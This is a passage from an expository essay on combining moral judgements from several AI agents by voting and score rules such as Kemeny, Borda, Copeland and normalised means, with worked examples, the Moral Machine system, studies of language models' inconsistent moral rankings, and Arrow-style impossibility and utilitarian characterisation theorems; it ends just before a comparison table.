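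Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, gives an equivalent formula for Kemeny's rule that shows how it handles cycles. The margin by which a beats b is n(a, b) − n(b, a). The formula penalises an ordering only where it overrules a majority, and the penalty is that majority's margin. Kemeny's rule therefore breaks a cycle by overruling the majorities with the smallest total margin. Suppose eleven agents rank the three options as follows.

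| Number of agents | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | R, P, Q |
| 4 | P, Q, R |
| 2 | Q, R, P |

R beats P by 7 to 4, P beats Q by 9 to 2, and Q beats R by 6 to 5, so the majorities form a cycle. Kemeny's rule reverses the last result, which has a margin of 1, and gives the order R, P, Q. The Borda count puts P first with 13 points, against 12 for R and 8 for Q, and reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60 gives the same order as Borda. Under Copeland's rule all three tie, since each beats one other. When majorities form a cycle, the choice of rank rule can matter as much as the choice between the mean and the median did for scores.

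Kemeny's rule has a good justification when the purpose of fusion is to recover a correct ordering. Under the Mallows model, each agent's ranking is an independent, noisy copy of the correct one, and every additional pair in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by the same factor. The probability of the whole profile then depends only on the total number of disagreements with the correct ordering, so Kemeny's ordering, which has the fewest disagreements, makes the profile most probable. The model is much less plausible when the agents represent different values, because their disagreements are then not errors.

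The drawback is that it can take a long time to compute. Three options have 6 possible orderings, ten have 3,628,800, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Researchers have known since 1989 that the problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Dwork, Kumar and colleagues (2001), in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web*, proved that it is NP-hard even with four rankings and asked about three. That question stayed open until July 2026, when Peters and Madarasi (2026), in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*, independently proved that the problem is also NP-hard with three. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found Peters's proof, which also has a computer-checked version.

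This hardness concerns the worst cases as the number of options grows. With up to about ten options, it is feasible to try every ordering. Some larger problems are easy as well. With two agents, any ordering that respects the pairs on which they agree is optimal, so the rule doesn't favour either order for the pairs on which they differ. Madarasi also identifies a threshold for larger panels. If more than two thirds of the agents agree on the order of each pair, the majorities cannot form a cycle and the Kemeny ordering is the majority ordering. This is because one agent's ranking can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle such as R over P, P over Q and Q over R, so average support for the three cannot exceed two thirds. For a fixed panel of three or more agents, the problem is hard if support may fall to two thirds or less. With five agents, at least four must agree on each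 pair, which seems a demanding condition for agents designed to represent different values.

### Ties and missing options

Borda and average rank still give the same order when options tie, provided that each tied option receives the average of the positions it shares and half a Borda point for each option it ties with.

Rounding scores before ranking, or treating small gaps as ties, can change the winner. Fairness and Authority prefer Q to P by only a tenth of a point. If both agents had scored the two options equally, each would have ranked P and Q at 1.5 and R at 3. P would then have 4 Borda points, Q 3 and R 2. P would also be the Condorcet winner, because only Loyalty would have a preference between P and Q. If only one of the two agents had tied them, P and Q would have drawn at 3.5 points each.

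Kemeny's rule needs a different distance when rankings contain ties. Kemeny and Laurie Snell's distance adds 2 for each pair that two rankings put in opposite orders, and 1 for each pair that only one of them ties. Without ties, it is twice the ordinary distance. Suppose Fairness and Authority both tie P with Q. The best strict ordering is P, Q, R, which is at a distance of 4 from Loyalty and 1 from each of the others, for a total of 6. But an ordering that ties P and Q above R has a total of 5. Users of the rule must therefore decide beforehand whether the answer may contain ties. A tie may be a reasonable result for a system that describes a group's values, but it does not help much if someone has to act.

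Allowing ties also enlarges the search. Three options have 6 strict orderings, 6 in which two options tie, and one in which all three tie, for a total of 13. Each ordering ranks groups of tied options, and it is strict if every group has only one member. Four options have 75 orderings, of which 24 are strict, and ten have 102,247,563, of which 3,628,800 are strict. Wu and colleagues, whose multilayer system combines five moral agents, describe their rankings, with or without ties, as points in a "Kemeny rank space". But their fusion rules use plain or weighted average ranks, which do not require this search.

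Agents may also rank only some of the options. In the version of the Borda count that Aslam and Montague use, the top option of five gets 5 points, the next gets 4, and so on. If an agent ranks only two options, the three unranked options split the remaining 3 + 2 + 1 points equally and get 2 each, as if they had tied for last place. This makes sense if the agent saw all the options and listed those it approved of, but it is unfair to an option that the agent never considered.

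Reciprocal rank fusion commonly gives an option a score of zero from any agent that did not list it, which is a severe penalty when lists are short. With k = 60, falling from first to fifth place lowers an option's score by 0.0010, while falling from fifth place off the list lowers it by 0.0154, about 15 times as much. The combined score then depends mostly on how many agents listed the option. Pairwise rules can instead compute n(a, b) from only the agents who ranked both options, although different pairs may then depend on different agents.

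### The Moral Machine as an election

The best-known attempt to settle moral questions by a computed vote is Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. About 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million of these choices. The system has four steps:

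1. Collect the choices. Each outcome is a list of 23 numbers, such as how many girls or dogs it involves and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally.
2. Learn a model of each respondent. It has one coefficient per feature, and an outcome's average utility is the sum of its features multiplied by their coefficients. Random noise of a fixed size is added, so the respondent usually prefers the outcome with the higher average utility, but not always. The coefficients are those that make the respondent's actual choices most probable.
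3. Average the coefficients over all respondents to get one summary model, since a car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models.
4. When a dilemma arises, treat the summary model as a population of voters whose rankings vary because of the noise, and apply a voting rule to those rankings.

Noothigattu and colleagues used a condition they call swap-dominance to show that the last step does not require a choice between Borda, Copeland and the other rules. Option a swap-dominates option b if every ranking that puts a above b is at least as common as the same ranking with a and b exchanged. In the summary model, an option with a higher average utility always swap-dominates one with a lower average utility. As a result, the option with the highest average utility wins or ties for first place under any rule that meets three mild requirements: it treats all voters alike, treats all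 options alike, and never harms a winning option because some voters have moved it up. Borda and Copeland both meet them, so the car only has to compute one utility per option and pick the highest.

This makes the system much closer to score fusion than its name suggests. Averaging the coefficients and then computing an option's utility gives the same number as computing each respondent's utility and averaging those. The system in effect averages learned scores, and the vote that follows cannot overturn the result. Averaging requires the scores to share a unit, and they do because the noise has the same size for everyone. As a result, a respondent who follows a simple pattern very consistently will tend to get larger coefficients, and so more influence, than one whose choices look erratic.

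The theorem also depends on the summary model. Real panels need not satisfy swap-dominance, and the running example does not. One agent ranks the options R, P, Q and none ranks them R, Q, P, so Q does not swap-dominate P. Without swap-dominance, the choice of rule can change which option is picked. Borda and Copeland pick Q, but a rule that selects the option with the fewest last places also meets all three requirements and picks P, which no agent ranks last.

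To test the averaging step, the researchers compared the summary model's choice with the Borda winner among rankings sampled from the individual respondents' models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This suggests that averaging first rarely changes the winner, at least for this population. The test could not show whether the system chooses what the respondents would have chosen, because nobody knew what that was. In simulations with 20 voters and five options, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter found the right winner 84.3% of the time, but Moral Machine respondents had made only about 14 comparisons each. Noothigattu and colleagues also acknowledge that respondents may have been poorly informed, and that it is contentious to let gender or profession count at all. In a later project with a food charity in Pittsburgh, the voters were a few dozen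 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the learned models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) replaced swap-dominance with weaker conditions. One is that a majority prefers a to b. Another is that, for every j, at least as many voters place a in their top j positions as place b there. If either condition orders all possible options consistently, many well-known rules again agree on a winner. They see this as useful to designers, who can justify a decision by the good properties of all those rules. The agreement still depends on the population's preferences containing no cycles. A model with one average utility per option guarantees this, but the preferences of a divided society may contain cycles.

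Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied how the averaging treats minorities. They imagined a majority and a minority, each with identical members, and treated each group's coefficients as an arrow of length 1. The minority's share of the disputed cases was smaller than its share of the population, and shrank as the angle between the arrows grew. In their model, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputed cases if the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% if they are 150 degrees apart.

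That criticism is fair if the standard is proportionality, but rank rules would do worse on that measure. With two options, Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and reciprocal rank fusion all reduce to a majority vote, so the minority in this model would never win. Feffer and colleagues note that taking the median of each coefficient has the same effect. Following one respondent picked at random would give the minority exactly its share, though many people would find that an unacceptable way to make a grave decision. Feffer and colleagues suggest that voting may need to be combined with deliberation.

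### Does a language model have a moral ranking?

Every rule so far assumes that each agent has a ranking. The transitivity study by Wasson and colleagues suggests that this assumption may be wrong for language models, since only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking. Each set covered all 21 pairs of seven one-sentence stories. There were six groups of stories, from more to less severe, and each model saw every group in both presentation orders. When a set fitted a ranking, the researchers derived that ranking with Copeland scores.

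Random answers would almost never form a ranking, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 two-way questions (0.24%) do so. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a ranking. In 6 of those, it followed the ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair.

A model might also hold several rankings and use a different one each time, which could even be desirable in a system that serves people with different values. Wasson and colleagues tested this too. If a model always judges x worse than y, and y worse than z, then every ranking it uses must rank x as worse than z, so it should always judge x worse than z. If it does so only half the time, no mixture of rankings can explain its choices. Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture, and none of Gemini's or Llama's did.

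Averaging each model's choice probabilities over its 12 sets gave four of the five models, including Gemini, a clear single ranking and also made them fit a mixture. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. Someone who saw only the averages would conclude that the models share a stable moral hierarchy, much like the one most people had in an earlier study.

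Part of the explanation is that an average of mixtures is itself a mixture, so averaging can create this kind of coherence from sets that lack it but can never destroy it. However, averaging can create or destroy consistency with a single ranking. Suppose that in one set a model judges x worse than y with probability 0.9, y worse than z with 0.6, and x worse than z with 0.9, which fits the ranking x, y, z from worst to best. In another set the probabilities are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits y, z, x. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, which form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them.

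Wasson and colleagues call the averaged hierarchy an artefact. That seems right for the middle of the ranking, but the separate sets give some support for the top and bottom. Physical harm came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and disloyalty and disrespect for authority took the last two places in 20. This pattern may still reflect the stories more than the principles, because human raters had judged the physical-harm story more severe than the disloyalty story in every set. Physical harm could also drop sharply when the presentation order changed. In one of Grok's sets, swerving to run over a squirrel ranked as the worst of the seven violations in one order and the second least bad in the other.

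This is a reason not to average a model's answers into one ranking before combining it with other agents' rankings. It may be safer to keep the ranking from each presentation order as a separate row in the profile, or to record a tie wherever swapping two options reverses the model's preference. Either way, an unstable preference influences the fused order less than a stable one.

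## Why scores and ranks can order the same options differently

An average of scores and an average of ranks can disagree because of how much each agent's scores drop from one rank to the next. The rank-score function describes these drops.

### The rank-score function

Hsu, Shapiro and Taksa (2002), in *Methods of data fusion in information retrieval*, defined this function while studying how to merge the results of several search systems. It takes a position and returns the score of the option in that position:

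f(r) = the agent's score for the option it ranks r-th

For Loyalty, f(1) = 10, f(2) = 8 and f(3) = 0. Fairness and Authority share a function, with f(1) = 6.0, f(2) = 5.9 and f(3) = 5.0.

The function never rises, because sorting puts the higher scores first. As *NCAA Bracket Prediction Using Machine Learning and Combinatorial Fusion Analysis* (2026) points out, it is also independent of the items being scored. An agent that gave Q 10, P 8 and R 0 would have the same rank-score function as Loyalty while holding the opposite view. (The distance between two agents' functions, known as cognitive diversity, can also serve to weight agents.)

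The Borda count amounts to replacing every agent's rank-score function with the same straight line. With three options, each agent's scores become 2, 1 and 0, whatever they were before.

### When the two methods must agree

Suppose every agent's score falls by the same fixed amount c with each rank. Agent i's score for option x is then

sᵢ(x) = aᵢ − c × rᵢ(x)

where rᵢ(x) is the rank that the agent gives x, and aᵢ is a constant that may differ between agents, since some are more lenient than others. Averaging over the agents gives

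mean score of x = (mean of the aᵢ) − c × (average rank of x)

The mean of the aᵢ is the same for every option and c is positive, so an option with a higher mean score always has a better average rank. The two methods therefore produce the same order, including any ties.

With two agents, mean scores and average ranks are guaranteed to order the options the same way only if all the gaps between neighbouring scores are equal, both within and across agents. Suppose one agent ranks x just above y and the other ranks y just above x. The two options tie on average rank, but they tie on mean score only if both agents score them the same distance apart. Since this disagreement can occur at any pair of neighbouring positions in each agent's ranking, every gap must be the same size.

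### Different ranges and uneven gaps

The condition can fail in two ways. Agents may spread their scores over different ranges, or an agent may leave larger gaps between scores at some positions than at others. The table shows each one separately, using invented scores and the rankings from the running example: R, P, Q for Loyalty, and Q, P, R for Fairness and Authority.

| Scores from first place to last | Total for R | Total for P | Total for Q | First by mean score | First after min-max | First by average rank |
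|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty 9, 6, 3; the others 3, 2, 1 | 11 | 10 | 9 | R | Q | Q |
| All three agents 10, 9, 0 | 10 | 27 | 20 | P | P | Q |

In the top row, each agent's scores are evenly spaced, but the gaps between Loyalty's scores are three times as large as the other agents'. The mean score is therefore equivalent to a weighted average rank in which Loyalty counts three times as much as each other agent. Min-max normalisation gives all the agents the same range, which removes all the disagreement between the score and rank orderings.

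In the bottom row the ranges are already equal, so min-max changes nothing. P wins on scores because every agent scores it almost as high as its favourite. P loses that advantage under ranking, which puts it exactly halfway between first and last. If the scores had been 10, 1 and 0 instead, P would have come last on scores and Q first. Uneven gaps can therefore help or hurt a compromise option, depending on whether the large gap is below or above it.

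The running example combines both causes, which is why it has three winners. R wins on raw scores because of Loyalty's wide range. Min-max removes that advantage but keeps the relative gaps within each row, and P wins because it is close to the top in all three rows. Ranking also evens out the gaps, and Q wins because two agents put it first.

Ranking is thus a more thorough kind of normalisation. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) makes this precise by showing that an option's Borda count, suitably scaled, is the average across agents of its position in each agent's own distribution of scores. That position is roughly the share of options that the agent scores no higher. If an agent's scores follow a bell curve, converting them to positions compresses the extremes, so an appalling option ends up only slightly below one that is merely bad.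 The result comes from a study of how developers train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard method fits a single score to each response, and the paper proves that, with enough data, these scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts.

### A figure-skating example

Wu and colleagues illustrate the difference between scores and ranks with three judges and eight skaters, d1 to d8. The last column below is the sum of the min-max scores, recomputed from the raw scores.

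| Skater | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total score | Total of ranks | Total after min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 29.1 (2nd) | 11 (3rd) | 1.99 (3rd) |
| d2 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 28.9 (3rd) | 13 (4th) | 1.68 (5th) |
| d3 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 29.6 (1st) | 7 (1st) | 2.45 (1st) |
| d4 | 9.5 | 9.3 | 9.7 | 28.5 (6th) | 17 (7th) | 1.31 (7th) |
| d5 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 9.5 | 28.8 (4th) | 14 (5th) | 1.94 (4th) |
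| d6 | 9.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 28.6 (5th) | 16 (6th) | 1.51 (6th) |
| d7 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 28.2 (7th) | 20 (8th) | 1.18 (8th) |
| d8 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 (8th) | 10 (2nd) | 2.00 (2nd) |

Judges 1 and 2 both ranked d8 first, with a perfect 10. Judge 3 gave it a 7, which was 2.4 points below that judge's next-lowest score, and d8 finished last on total score. When ranks are combined instead, the 7 counts only as eighth place, and d8 finishes second. Wu and colleagues describe the 7 as manipulation and present ranks as a way to limit the damage. They also suggest plotting the rank-score functions, which would show Judge 3's scores falling gently over the first seven places and then dropping steeply.

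But most of d8's recovery does not require ranks. After min-max normalisation, d8 is second again, because the distance between Judge 3's best and worst scores can no longer exceed the corresponding distance for the other judges. Much of the original difference therefore came from Judge 3's range of 3 points, against 0.7 and 0.8 for the others. (Wu and colleagues print a normalised score of 0.75 from Judge 2 for d3. It should be 0.875, but d3 comes first either way.)

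However, d8 is ahead of d1 for second place by only about 0.01, and with variance normalisation it comes fourth, behind d3, d1 and d5. Variance normalisation leaves the 7 much further below Judge 3's other scores, relative to their spread, so the 7 still lowers d8's combined score considerably.

Min-max and ranks still order d2 and d5 differently because the gaps between scores are uneven. Judge 3 ranked d2 four places above d5, which is enough to put d2 ahead when ranks are combined. In points, the difference was 0.4, which min-max shrinks to 0.13. Judge 3's lowest score, a 7, stretched the range so much that the other seven skaters all have normalised scores between 0.8 and 1 from that judge. Judge 3 therefore loses most of their influence over the order of those seven. The same could happen to a moral agent that strongly condemns one option and makes careful distinctions among the rest.

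The disagreement depends on Judge 3's score for d8. If that score had been 9.3, a tenth of a point below d7's, total scores and total ranks would have put all eight skaters in the same order. The scores from Judges 1 and 3 would then drop by exactly 0.1 points per rank, and Judge 2's would too except for one gap of 0.2, so the agreement condition would nearly hold.

In skating, a 7 next to two 10s looks like bias or a mistake, because the judges are supposed to be assessing the same performance. But suppose d8 is an action, and Judge 3 gives it the 7 because it is the only agent that notices a broken promise. The low total would then be a useful warning, and converting the scores to ranks would almost remove it. Until 2004, international skating competitions used judges' marks only to place the skaters in order. When the sport's governing body replaced that system, it objected, among other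 things, that placements did not measure the exact differences between performances.

### When a gap is noise and when it is information

Ranking treats Fairness's gap of 0.1 and Loyalty's gap of 8 as equal steps, which is an improvement if the gaps differ in size mainly because the agents use the scale differently.

Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) gives some evidence of this for moral ratings. It describes a comparison of two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o, with the average ratings of 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's, but the models rated good actions higher and bad actions lower. One model used only 9 different scores and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different values, partly because averaging produces values that no individual would have given.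 Still, scores that bunch together and run to extremes will have a misleading range and misleading gaps. Ranks help with both problems, but they cannot separate situations that a model scored the same.

Uneven gaps can also arise from the scale alone, because a judge's boundaries between ratings may be unevenly spaced. If two boundaries lie close together, a small improvement in quality can raise the rating by 2 points. Ahn's method, AGORA, estimates each judge's boundaries from the ratings and corrects for them without discarding the distances. But it typically needs hundreds of rated items, and it assumes that all the judges assess the same underlying quality, which agents with different values do not.

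Ranks limit the effect of errors in large gaps between scores, but they magnify errors in tiny ones. If Fairness had scored P at 6.0 and Q at 5.9, instead of the reverse, the Borda winner would have changed from Q to P. R would still have led on raw scores, and P would still have led after min-max. The choice of scoring scale could be enough to cause such a reversal, and no scale is reliably the best. Across 30 combinations of dataset and model, each of the five score ranges that Liu and colleagues tried gave the best agreement with human scores at least once. It therefore seems wise to treat gaps as small as the one between P and Q as ties before ranking.

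*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) shows that scores can hold useful information beyond the ranks even when nobody knows how the judges distort their scales, contrary to what many researchers have held. In the paper's simplest case, two reviewers each score one of two items, assigned at random, so there are no rankings to compare. Suppose a lenient reviewer would give the better item 9 and the worse one 8, while a strict reviewer would give them 4 and 2. If the lenient reviewer gets the better item, the scores are 9 and 2, and the better item has the higher score. If the strict reviewer gets it, the scores are 4 and 8, and the worse item has the higher score. Always trusting the higher score is therefore right half the time, no better than tossing a coin.

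But the gap is 7 points when the higher score is right and only 4 when it is wrong. Whenever the worse item gets the higher score, the gap is smaller than it would be if the reviewers had swapped items, as long as each reviewer would score the better item higher. Wang and Shah therefore choose the higher-scoring item with a probability that rises with the gap. With one of the formulas they suggest, the probability is 0.9375 for a gap of 7 and 0.9 for a gap of 4, so the method is right 51.9% of the time, which is a small gain. The proof assumes that there is a correct order which every reviewer would recognise, so it does not cover agents that disagree because they hold different values.

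Ranking is most likely to remove moral information when a gap between scores marks a real change in seriousness, such as the difference between an awkward conversation and a ruined career. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025), which used Borda points to compare language models' financial advice, lists the assumption of equal intervals between ranks as a weakness of the method, because judges may see larger differences in quality near the top. In moral questions, the large gap may just as well be at the bottom, between acceptable options and an unacceptable one. A gap is more trustworthy if it persists when the agent scores the options again on another scale and in another order.

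### Two options

With only two options, rank fusion is a majority vote. Each agent has only one gap between its scores, so its gaps cannot be uneven, and the two methods can disagree only because the agents' score ranges differ. Suppose the choice in the running example is between saying nothing (R) and reporting the colleague (Q). Fairness and Authority each prefer Q by 1 point, so Q wins the vote two to one. Loyalty prefers R by 10 points, so R wins on mean score.

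Normalising the scores does not protect such a minority. With two options, min-max normalisation gives every agent's preferred option 1 and the other 0, and variance normalisation gives them 1 and −1, so adding up the normalised scores amounts to counting votes. Intensity can affect a two-way choice only if the original gaps between scores are kept, which requires a common unit.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (Manski, 2024) discusses a condition, proposed by the social choice theorist Marcus Pivato, under which the two methods agree. It is based on the difference in utility between the two options for each voter. Majority voting follows the sign of the median difference and adding up utilities follows the sign of the mean, so the methods agree when the signs match. In the example, the differences in favour of R are 10, −1 and −1, so the median is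 −1 and the mean is about 2.7. The methods can disagree only if the differences are lopsided, for example when a few people have much more at stake than the rest. Pivato regards agreement as a mild assumption. Manski is more cautious, and caution seems right for moral panels, because designers often choose the agents for their different concerns.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which the minority clearly has the better claim. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80% of the customers are well off, mentioning the grant does more good on average whenever a low-income student gains more than four times what a well-off student loses. But the feedback records only which answer each customer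 prefers, not how much they gain or lose. They prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order by average utility, even with unlimited data. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. An agent may exaggerate on purpose, too.

Manski shows that a vote gives little information about total welfare. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, everyone gives the current policy 0.5, and 60% vote for a new one. Each supporter's utility from the new policy must be between 0.5 and 1, and each opponent's between 0 and 0.5. The new policy's average utility is therefore between 0.3 and 0.8, so it could be better or worse than the current policy. Manski proves that the range of possible averages includes the current policy's average whatever the vote.

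One reasonable response is to choose the policy with the smaller worst-case loss. Keeping the current policy could lose up to 0.3 and switching could lose up to 0.2, so this criterion favours switching. If everyone gave the current policy 0.7 instead, supporters of the new policy could gain less from it and opponents could lose more. The worst-case loss would then be 0.18 for keeping the current policy and 0.28 for switching, so the same vote would favour keeping it. In general, the new policy needs a share of the vote larger than the current policy's average utility, rather than a simple majority. This rule could suit moral panels whose agents have scored an existing practice on a shared scale but can only say whether they prefer an alternative to it.

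## What each rule guarantees and what it gives up

Invariance requires a fusion rule to produce the same order from any two tables of scores that express the same judgements. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) used this requirement in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* to compare rules for social decisions. They asked which changes to the numbers leave their meaning intact, and which rules give the same result before and after every such change. Four cases matter most for moral agents.

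| What the scores mean | Changes that must not affect the result | Rules that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Only each agent's own order | Any increasing change, different for each agent | Borda, Kemeny, Copeland, reciprocal rank fusion |
| Relative gaps within each agent | A new zero and a new unit for each agent | Means of normalised scores, and all the rank rules |
| Gaps, also between agents | A new zero for each agent, one new unit for all | Raw mean, and all the rules above |
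| Only the order of all the agents' scores taken together | One increasing change, the same for all agents | Minimum, median (odd number of agents), and the rank rules |

A rule whose ranking stays the same under more kinds of changes to the scores uses less of the information in the table. The median needs an odd number of agents to guarantee the same ranking when every score is transformed by the same increasing function, because with an even number it averages the two middle scores. For example, an option with middle scores of 0 and 10 has a median of 5 and beats an option whose middle scores are both 4. If every agent reported the square root of its score instead, the medians would be 1.58 and 2, and the order would reverse.

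### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 what a rule can achieve if it uses only rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states his conditions as follows:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Ordering: the result is a complete ranking without cycles, though it may contain ties.
- Pareto principle: if every agent prefers one option to another, the fused order does too.
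- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the fused order of two options depends only on how the agents rank those two. Adding, removing or re-ranking a third option makes no difference.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no agent whose preferences always prevail, whatever the others think.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions. Pairwise majority voting fails only the ordering condition.

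The standard proof starts from a group of agents that always prevails when its members agree, and shows that a smaller group must have the same power. Suppose Loyalty and Fairness form such a group, and the agents' rankings form a cyclic profile: Loyalty ranks the options R, P, Q, Fairness ranks them P, Q, R, and Authority ranks them Q, R, P. Loyalty and Fairness both prefer P to Q, so the fused order has P above Q. If it also has R above Q, Loyalty has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer Q to R. Otherwise Q is level with or above R, which puts P above R, and Fairness has prevailed alone, because the other two prefer R to P.

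An agent that prevails in this way on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose Loyalty prevailed on R over Q. By independence, it does so whenever the agents rank those two options as they did in that case. Now let Loyalty rank the options R, Q, P while the other agents both put Q first. R is above Q because Loyalty prevails, and Q is above P because everyone agrees. R must therefore be above P, whatever the others think about R and P. Repeating this step for other pairs shows that Loyalty is a dictator. The Pareto principle guarantees that the group of all agents prevails when it agrees, so the argument can always start with that group and shrink it.

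One solution is to give up universal domain. Suppose the options lie on a line, for example from the mildest response to the most severe, and each agent likes an option less the further it is from that agent's favourite. Majorities then cannot form a cycle, and with an odd number of agents the middle agent's favourite is the Condorcet winner. The running example fits this pattern, with P between R and Q, because no agent ranks P last, whereas in the cyclic profile Authority does. Moral options that differ mainly in severity may often fit the pattern, but options that involve different duties have no obvious order.

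### Scores without a common unit

Numerical scores contain more information than ranks, but Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds for them if each agent's scale has its own zero and unit.

The reason is that independence lets a rule use only two scores per agent when it orders two options. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, write out the argument. Suppose an agent gives two options the scores u and v, and we want to turn them into any other two numbers U and V in the same order. Multiplying the scores by

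a = (V − U) / (v − u)

and then adding U − a × u does this, and a is positive because the order is the same. Loyalty's scores of 8 for P and 10 for R become 0 and 1,000 if we multiply by 500 and subtract 4,000. If Loyalty's unit and zero are arbitrary, both versions mean the same thing, so the rule must treat a gap of 2 and a gap of 1,000 alike. All that remains is that Loyalty prefers R to P.

A third score would help, because rescaling does not change the ratio between two gaps. But letting the fused order of any three options depend on all the scores for those three does not weaken independence enough to avoid Arrow's theorem. D'Aspremont and Gevers build on a result by Julian Blau to show that, when there are more than three options, this milder condition implies the original one. The same is true if three is replaced by any larger number short of the full set. A normalised mean avoids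 Arrow's theorem only by giving up independence, since it uses the scores of every option on the list.

A rule can also avoid Arrow's impossibility result if the scores have a meaningful zero. Suppose all agents agree that scores below 0 mean "wrong", but their scores otherwise express only an order. A rule can then rank first the option that the fewest agents judge wrong, and let one agent, named in advance, break ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rule of this kind meets all of Arrow's conditions. It suits a scale like the one from -10 to 10, but with few agents ties will be common, which gives the tie-breaking agent a lot of power.

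### Why comparable gaps lead to the sum

With a common unit, much more becomes possible. d'Aspremont and Gevers assume at least three options and a rule that produces an ordering for every possible table of scores. They then impose four conditions:

- independence, now applied to scores instead of ranks
- the strong Pareto principle: if no agent scores y above x and at least one scores x above y, then x ranks above y
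- anonymity: swapping the agents' rows does not change the result
- invariance when each agent's zero changes separately and everyone's unit changes together

Ranking the options by their total scores, which gives the same order as the raw mean, is provably the only rule that meets all four conditions. A designer who weights agents by credence or reliability therefore gives up anonymity.

The running example shows how the proof works. R's scores are 10, 5 and 5. Suppose for a moment that Fairness and Authority had scored P at 6 instead of 5.9, so that P's scores are 8, 6 and 6. Both totals are 20, and the conditions imply a tie:

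1. Sort each option's scores from lowest to highest. R has 5, 5, 10 and P has 6, 6, 8. Anonymity, together with independence and Pareto, guarantees that this does not affect the comparison.
2. In each position, subtract the smaller of the two numbers from both. This only shifts zeros, and leaves R with 0, 0, 2 and P with 1, 1, 0.
3. Sort again, which gives R 0, 0, 2 and P 0, 1, 1. Subtracting again leaves R with 0, 0, 1 and P with 0, 1, 0.
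4. Sort once more. Both options now have 0, 0, 1, so they tie.

None of these steps can change which option ranks higher, so the original options also tie. Two agents give the real P 5.9 instead of 6, and no agent scores it higher than the imagined P. By the strong Pareto principle, the real P ranks below the imagined P, and therefore below R.

The proof depends heavily on shifting each agent's zero separately, which assumes that score levels are not comparable. This is odd for agents that share a scale from 0 to 10, where a common zero seems at least as plausible as a common unit. d'Aspremont and Gevers themselves regard full comparability as the natural assumption once any comparison between agents is allowed. Maskin (1978), in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls the basis of their result somewhat arbitrary and derives the sum from full comparability instead. With at least three agents,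 his version also requires that small changes in scores do not cause large changes in the fused order, and that agents who are indifferent between all the options do not affect it.

If only levels are comparable, the scores can no longer be summed. Blackorby and Bossert report that the only rules that then satisfy anonymity, the ordinary Pareto principle and the same ban on sudden jumps are those that always use one fixed position in the sorted scores, which they call positional dictatorships. The minimum uses the lowest score, and the median of three agents uses the second. Different agents may hold the deciding position for different options.

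### Where a common unit could come from

These theorems assume that people's utilities, the numerical values they attach to outcomes, share a common unit. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when that assumption is justified. In their simplest case, people judge bundles of goods, and an extra amount t of one particular good raises everyone's utility by t. That good then serves as a yardstick that does not depend on anyone's preferences. More generally, the yardstick can be any change to the options that comes in measured amounts and raises everyone's utility equally. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for utilities with such a yardstick, adding them up is still the only rule that satisfies d'Aspremont and Gevers's conditions.

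Often the agents' scores have no common unit. There is none if no change to an option would raise every agent's score. A fixed reduction in harm might serve as a unit for several moral agents, but only if all of them count it as an improvement, and by the same amount everywhere on the scale. The theory also assumes a continuous range of options, so a table of three options is not enough to find a unit.

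There may also be several possible common units, and the sum depends on which one we choose. For preferences between gambles, Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known methods each amount to adding up utilities in a different common unit. One adds the utilities that represent people's choices between gambles, another first rescales them to the same range, and the third multiplies them. In the running example, the raw mean puts R first, while the min-max mean and the product put P first. Caradonna and Raines's result suggests that such disagreements may be more about which unit to use than about whether to add.

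Even where a yardstick exists, equal scores may not reflect equal moral weight. Caradonna and Raines claim only that it is consistent to treat the scores as if they shared a unit. It seems reasonable to require at least this consistency of anyone who averages scores from agents with different values.

### Five rules compared

The table applies these conditions to the most common rules. "Normalised mean" covers both min-max and variance normalisation.

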